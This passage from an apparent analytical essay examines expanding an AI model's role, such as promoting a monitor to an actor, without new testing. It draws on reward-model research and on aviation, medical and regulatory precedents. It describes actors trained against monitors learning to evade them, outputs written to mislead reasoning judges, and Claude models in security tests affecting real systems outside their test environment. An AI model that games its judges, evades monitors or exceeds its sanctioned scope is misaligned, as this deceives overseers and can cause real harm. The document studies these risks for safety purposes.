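If quality and error vary equally, half of any apparent improvement is error. This would make the gain smaller than it looks, but it could never make quality fall as the score rises, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that there is also another cause.

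One possible explanation is that the scorer is judging outputs unlike those it learned from. Developers train it on the original model's outputs, but the actor produces fewer outputs of that kind as training proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the scorer can't represent the true reward exactly, training may fail to reach the best actor even with unlimited data of the original kind.

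A model's earlier test results still carry over to some new uses. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a scorer's benchmark result correlated at 0.87 with how well it picked the best of several outputs (best-of-n). Benchmark results carry over less reliably to reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ from the actor's. It also finds that a perfectly accurate scorer is best for best-of-n but can be a worse training reward than a less accurate one, because training needs clear differences between scores as well as the right order.

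*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training separately. Among other things, it measures how often two responses to the same question receive identical rewards, because its training method relies on differences in reward within a group of responses. A monitor that only answers "allow" or "block" would produce many ties, even if it were accurate.

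How hard can a developer safely optimize against a scorer? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a scorer trained on M comparisons. The largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

**√min(log M, K)**

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. While K is below log M, more optimization can help. Above that, the data are the constraint, and optimizing harder risks making the outputs worse. Doubling the gain that the data can support takes about the fourth power of the data, or a trillion comparisons in place of a thousand.

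Aouad and colleagues tested the role of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, raising M from 600 to 300,000. The predicted curve fitted the best gains closely. A plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that returns from extra data shrink rapidly. The experiments selected or reweighted a fixed model's outputs and didn't involve training a model. The formula also gives no figure for a monitor like Claude Code's, because that monitor is a general language model following written rules, not a scorer fitted to a known number of comparisons.

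Giving the judge time to reason doesn't remove the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges also scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge because they had learned to write outputs that mislead judges. The same strategies worked on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. A developer who checks the trained actor with a second judge may therefore see an improvement that isn't real.

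*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports a better outcome. Its judge scored answers against a written rubric and a source passage that the actor couldn't see, and the actor received no reward when the judgment was badly formatted. Rewards on held-out questions rose along with rewards in training. This is evidence that the gains weren't limited to the training questions, but the same judge scored both sets, so a trick that fooled the judge on both would have produced the same result.

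Training an actor against a monitor can also ruin the monitor's ability to catch that actor's dangerous actions. Suppose an actor attempts 100 dangerous actions per million, and the monitor catches 83. If training eliminates 79 of those 83 but none of the 17 the monitor misses, the actor attempts only 21, but 17 still get through, and the monitor's conditional recall drops from 83% to 19%. If a quarter of the 79 come back in a form the monitor doesn't recognize, about 37 get through, more than twice as many as before training. Something like this happened in Smith and colleagues' loan example, where the model got past the monitor by writing harsher summaries.

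Training could also teach the actor to avoid danger more generally and remove some of the 17. The developer can't tell which of these outcomes occurred from the number of alarms, because it falls to about the same level in all of them. To find out, the developer needs fresh labels on the trained actor's outputs. A second monitor that played no part in training can also help if it has different blind spots.

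### How Boeing's MCAS gained authority

Official investigations documented in unusual detail how Boeing gave flight software on its 737 MAX a larger role. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, and its nose tended to pitch up in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

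According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS could at first act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners don't normally meet. Both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) had to exceed set limits, and MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. But test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, and on March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign. MCAS could now act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and could activate repeatedly.

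Boeing designed the MCAS software for high-speed turns and then modified it for a different problem, but failed to update its preliminary system safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that neither this assessment nor the certification plans described the new low-speed role. The panel's chair wrote that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system into "a much more aggressive" one.

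The name helped hide the change. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. Boeing had also used the name MCAS for a system on a military tanker. That version had at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

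About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

Boeing says it told regulators many times that MCAS's operating range had grown, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in test flights. Even if this is true, it may not have helped much. In a report quoted by Courthouse News, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not.

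In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The committee blamed a series of failures, including wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, so an updated document alone might not have prevented the crashes. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA technical staff would probably have demanded a special review if they had fully understood MCAS, and that this review would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control.

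The comparison with AI models is imperfect in three ways. MCAS was an actor from the beginning, whereas a promoted monitor may be acting for the first time. Boeing changed the MCAS software, which gave investigators a date and two numbers to compare, but a language model can gain authority without any software change because people stop reading its verdicts. MCAS also followed fixed rules, so engineers could work out what it would do with a false sensor reading. For a language model in a new role, they can only estimate error rates, and the estimates depend on which cases they choose to test.

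Few public cases from 2025 or 2026 clearly show an AI model doing harm after it was given a larger role without new testing. The closest may be the security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems, because actions that should have affected only a test environment had effects outside it. But nobody had decided to give those models a larger role. Smaller expansions of a model's role are probably common, such as when Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Outsiders can seldom identify them, because they would need to know exactly which role the company tested the model for.

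### Testing every model for its most demanding role

A company could test every model once, for the most demanding role the model might ever have, instead of retesting it at each promotion. The main advantage is that this protects the company even when nobody notices a promotion. Functional continuity review works only if somebody asks whether the model's function has changed and gets an accurate answer. Boeing and the FAA followed a formal process for design changes, but the people who most needed to understand the new MCAS still didn't. A single standard is also simpler to administer, since teams can't argue that their use of a model is only advisory.

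Under this rule, the company would have rejected Model X, which failed as an actor, and lost a monitor that saves about 377,000 dollars per million actions on the test projects. The rule would also require much more testing. Model X qualified as an added monitor on 60 dangerous actions and 5,000 harmless ones, but by the rule of three, an actor on the customer database would need 600,000 trials without harm, because the limit there is five harmful actions per million.

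No role is the most demanding in every respect. A model that almost never does anything dangerous may still be bad at spotting danger in another agent's work, and a perfectly accurate scorer may be a poor training reward. A single test for all roles would therefore have to be a collection of tests, and even that couldn't measure a monitor's recall on an actor that nobody has built yet.

For aircraft, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, with effort proportional to the change's impact. It also recommended that manufacturers point out any change of function as early as possible, however minor the hazard first seemed. An AI company could follow the same principle. A quick check of error rates may be enough if a monitor starts reading one more kind of log, but a monitor that gains the power to change a database needs the full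 test for an actor.

Proportionate testing is better for most monitors because a single high standard would reject some useful ones. A single high standard is easier to justify for a general-purpose agent that any team can connect to new tools in an afternoon, especially if its mistakes would be irreversible.

Proportionate testing still depends on somebody noticing that the model's role has grown, and software can help with that. If Model X's account can only return verdicts, somebody has to grant it a new permission before it can act, and the company can require a test first. The model's role also grows when people stop checking its verdicts, but checking permissions won't detect this. To detect it, the company could mix some deliberately wrong verdicts into the ones its reviewers receive, hold back the actions those verdicts concern, and count how many of the errors the reviewers correct.

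## How medicine and law handle a change of role

In the United States, a company can't sell radiology software for one role based on test results from another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies AI software for medical images by what it does for the radiologist, and the type determines what evidence the company must provide.

| Type of software | What it does | What the company must show, besides a test of the software alone |
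|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Radiologists do better with it |
| Diagnosis | Assesses how suspicious a lesion looks | Radiologists do better with it |
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent images so they read them sooner | Triage works, for example by shortening the wait for urgent images |

### Testing the software and testing its readers

A *standalone test* runs the software without a radiologist on images whose correct answers are known. It measures recall and false alarms, much like the tests of AI monitors. In a *reader study*, radiologists interpret images with and without the software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends leaving at least four weeks between sessions that use the same images, so that readers don't remember them. The usual comparison is with a radiologist working unaided. If the software is meant as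 a second reader, the comparison can be with two clinicians reading each image.

A reader study is necessary because detection software affects patients only through the person who sees its marks, and good software doesn't always improve that person's decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that covered the colonoscopy studies, also describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could use it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. This was a single trial of open-ended diagnosis, and AI has helped doctors more with spotting things in images.

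According to FDA, a company may not need a reader study if its new software does the same job as an approved product and, on the same images, has higher sensitivity (recall) without making more false marks. FDA also recommends checking whether the two products mark the same structures, because products with equal scores can affect radiologists differently.

Triage software has a narrower role. Under the federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, it doesn't mark places on the image or remove any image from the queue. Radiologists still read every image, so a missed emergency waits as long as it would have without the software. One product for detecting collapsed lungs had a sensitivity of 94.2% on 619 chest X-rays, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. It therefore missed about 8 of the 139 positive cases, but a radiologist would still have read them.

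If a hospital used the same software to decide which X-rays nobody needed to read, those eight patients would go undiagnosed. The software's standalone score would be the same, but the hospital would be relying on it rather than using it as an added monitor. The FDA's guidance on detection software does not cover software that removes the clinician's reading, and the agency tells companies to ask it what evidence it would require.

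### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology AI, asked FDA to relax these rules. Under the proposal, a company with one approved product could release others without a new review if it monitored them after release and met certain other conditions. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, approval of a triage product would count only toward other triage products. But approval for detection would also count toward diagnosis, and vice versa, because the petitioner considered the rules for those types "largely aligned".

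The rules for detection software and diagnosis software look similar on paper. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires a standalone test and evidence that readers improve when they use the software, and the same two requirements apply to detection software.

FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, for reasons Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Detection software has to find something on an image, while diagnosis software may only have to score a finding that the radiologist has already picked out. FDA said these tasks require different evaluation methods. The images, the experts and the way of establishing the correct answer may all have to change, so a company that tested one product well might not know how to test the other.

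The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. FDA disagreed, because the correct answer often isn't available when the radiologist sees the software's output. A radiologist may need a biopsy to find out whether a mark on a screening mammogram is a cancer or a false alarm, and a missed cancer may not be found until much later. AI monitors have the same problem, because a user who approves a command on the monitor's advice may never learn that the command did harm.

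To support its case, FDA said that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of these applications came from companies that already had an approved product. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai replied that this may reflect FDA's expectations more than the companies themselves. Both readings are possible. Because every one of these applications was put on hold, the holds can't show whether experienced companies test their products better than new ones do, but they do show that FDA questioned experienced companies' evidence too.

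Harrison.ai would prefer to rely mainly on standalone tests, arguing that reader studies are expensive and that clinicians routinely check the software's suggestions. The GPT-4 trial gives reason to doubt that such checking is enough, because the doctors in it were free to check the model's suggestions and still gained little from its accuracy. But delay can also harm patients. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night may have no alternative to the software, and a product that is merely useful could help its patients while the company runs a larger study.

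### Why MASAI tested a whole procedure

European breast screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce that work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI had several roles at once.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw after a first look without the marks. Radiologists could see every score and were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

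The researchers couldn't have predicted the result by testing each role separately. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram scored 2 might look less carefully, while one who sees a mark might notice a cancer that both readers would otherwise have missed. These effects could cancel out or reinforce each other. Only comparing the whole procedure with double reading, which it would replace, could show whether women would be better or worse off.

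The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
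| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI-supported procedure needed 44% fewer readings.

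Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading. This is an acceptance criterion in the sense used for AI monitors, because it fixed both the comparator and the limit in advance. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was just under the 20% limit, so the procedure met its criterion. The interval also included no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction.

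The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Doctors found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group but only 11 fewer between screenings, so the AI group had 65 more cancers in total. Some of these extra cancers may be ones the AI helped find years early, which would be a benefit. Others might never have harmed the patient, and chance may account for part of the difference. The trial wasn't designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers the screening found.

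### Reading without a radiologist

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial provides no direct evidence about screening without radiologists. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

Hospitals could save much more work by leaving low-risk mammograms unread. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated from past examinations that leaving mammograms scored 1 to 5 unread would have given radiologists 54% fewer to read and reduced false positives by 39%. Radiologists would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening, or 1.6%. At the detection rate in MASAI's AI group, missing 1.6% of cancers would mean about one missed cancer per 10,000 women screened.

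Some health systems might accept that loss, particularly if radiologists are scarce. But the estimate comes from old images to which the researchers had added cancer cases, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before, which a trial would have to test.

AI had a larger role in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers in that trial as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). People were still involved, because examinations with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The result supports using AI to choose which images people discuss, but it is weaker evidence for letting AI make the final decision.

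*Ten Years* also combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean trial in which AI helped a single radiologist. It estimated that 13% more cancers were detected with AI, but advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions. An average across different roles doesn't describe how well AI performs in any of them.

Software can qualify for use without a specialist if a trial tests it that way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, meaning it missed about one case in eight, and its specificity was 90.7%. These results met targets agreed with the FDA. Relying on this software could clearly improve care for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, but worsen it for those who already see a specialist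 every year.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is giving an AI system more authority in stages. In a state pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, reviewers later check a random sample of about 10%.

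The AI does the same work at every stage, and only the timing and amount of checking change. Results from the first 250 patients are therefore better evidence about the next 1,000 than most test results are about a new role. The AI can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, which limits the harm from a bad decision.

The numbers of patients are small, though. The table uses the rule of three to show what an error-free run of cases would establish about the error rate. It also shows the chance that a physician who recognizes every error would see at least one if the true rate were 1% or 0.1%. It includes 100 and 500 cases for comparison with Utah's 250 and 1,250.

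| Cases reviewed | Error rate ruled out if there are no errors (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing an error at a true rate of 1% | Chance at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | Nearly 100% | 71% |

If the AI gets one renewal in 100 wrong, the first 250 cases would very probably include an error. If an error affects only one patient in 1,000, the first 250 cases would probably not include it, and there is a 29% chance that it would not appear in any of the 1,250 cases. This many cases may be enough for drugs that do little harm when renewed by mistake, but not for drugs that can kill.

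The 10% sample is instead meant to detect whether the system gets worse after an update or a change in its patients. Suppose the AI renews 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If the error rate rose to 1%, the first error would appear in the sample after about five weeks on average, by which time the AI would have made about ten bad renewals. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner, but reviewing records alone can't detect a bad drug reaction that nobody recorded.

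Dinsmore reports that the first 250 cases are counted separately for each class of drug. If one set of 250 covered all the drugs, physicians would see only one or two renewals per drug on average, and some drugs might not appear at all.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urges caution. Staged review is still much better than removing the physician on the first day. It would be stronger if each stage had a published pass mark, such as the number of corrected prescriptions at which physician approval would still be required.

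### A change of purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) also ties a company's duties to what a system is for, and it applies well beyond medicine. An annex lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Systems for these uses are normally "high-risk", so the provider must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight.

Article 6 makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because they don't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify if it does one of the following:

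- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the person's assessment unless somebody properly reviews it;
- prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

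The exception for detecting departures from earlier patterns covers a kind of monitor. The Act's example is software that checks a teacher's past grades and flags possible inconsistencies. The same software would lose the exception if the school let it change the grades. None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles individual people, so calling a tool preparatory doesn't exempt it from the requirements if it evaluates each applicant's personality.

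Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. For example, if an employer buys a general chatbot to summarize job applications and then uses it to rank the applicants, the employer becomes responsible for showing that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a system is already high-risk, changing the purpose for which it was assessed counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment.

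The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date these requirements would apply to the uses in the annex. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

These rules would miss many changes of role for coding agents. Deleting branches from a shared server isn't on the list of sensitive uses, however much authority the agent has. A company could turn an advisory code reviewer into one that merges changes by itself, and the system wouldn't become high-risk under the Act. The Act classifies systems mainly by the kind of decision at stake, and an agent can do expensive damage in areas the Act doesn't list.

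### Bank models outside their original scope

In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency warned that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. They told banks to keep monitoring a model after approval, partly to check that any extension beyond its original scope was valid.

This approach covers more than a list of sensitive uses would, because it applies to any model whose output a bank relies on. A model built to estimate losses on mortgages would need new evidence before the bank used it for business loans, even if its software hadn't changed. But the guidance depends on the bank noticing the new use, and it was written for models that turn data into estimates. An agent that can read email, write code and move money doesn't produce a single estimate to compare with the actual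 outcome.

### Whether intended use fits general-purpose models

All these rules work best when somebody can say in advance what a system is for, which is difficult with a general-purpose model. In its comment on the Harrison.ai petition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) noted that such models can do many tasks with minimal training for each. A hospital could switch one from describing images to recommending treatment by changing a sentence in its prompt.

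No one can test every possible use in advance, and testing even a long list of specific uses is expensive. Harrison.ai describes AI that looks for more than 100 findings in one image, but its nine FDA clearances cover 13 uses in chest X-rays and brain scans. The company argues that requirements designed for narrow products delay broad ones. This argument is strongest when a product adds findings but keeps the same role. Even then, the radiologist's task changes somewhat, since FDA's guidance lists the number of marks as a factor that can affect a reader's performance.

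One response is to approve a particular product built on the model, with its prompt, inputs and permissions fixed, so that a new prompt or permission would make it a different product. This rule would suit Claude Code's command monitor fairly well, because the monitor has one narrow job.

A general agent is harder to fit into this scheme because users choose its tasks and connect it to new tools. Its developer can still define a role by what the agent is able to do. The US rule does this for triage software, which can't remove an image from the queue, whatever its maker intends. An agent that can read a database but not change it would need new tests before anyone let it make changes.
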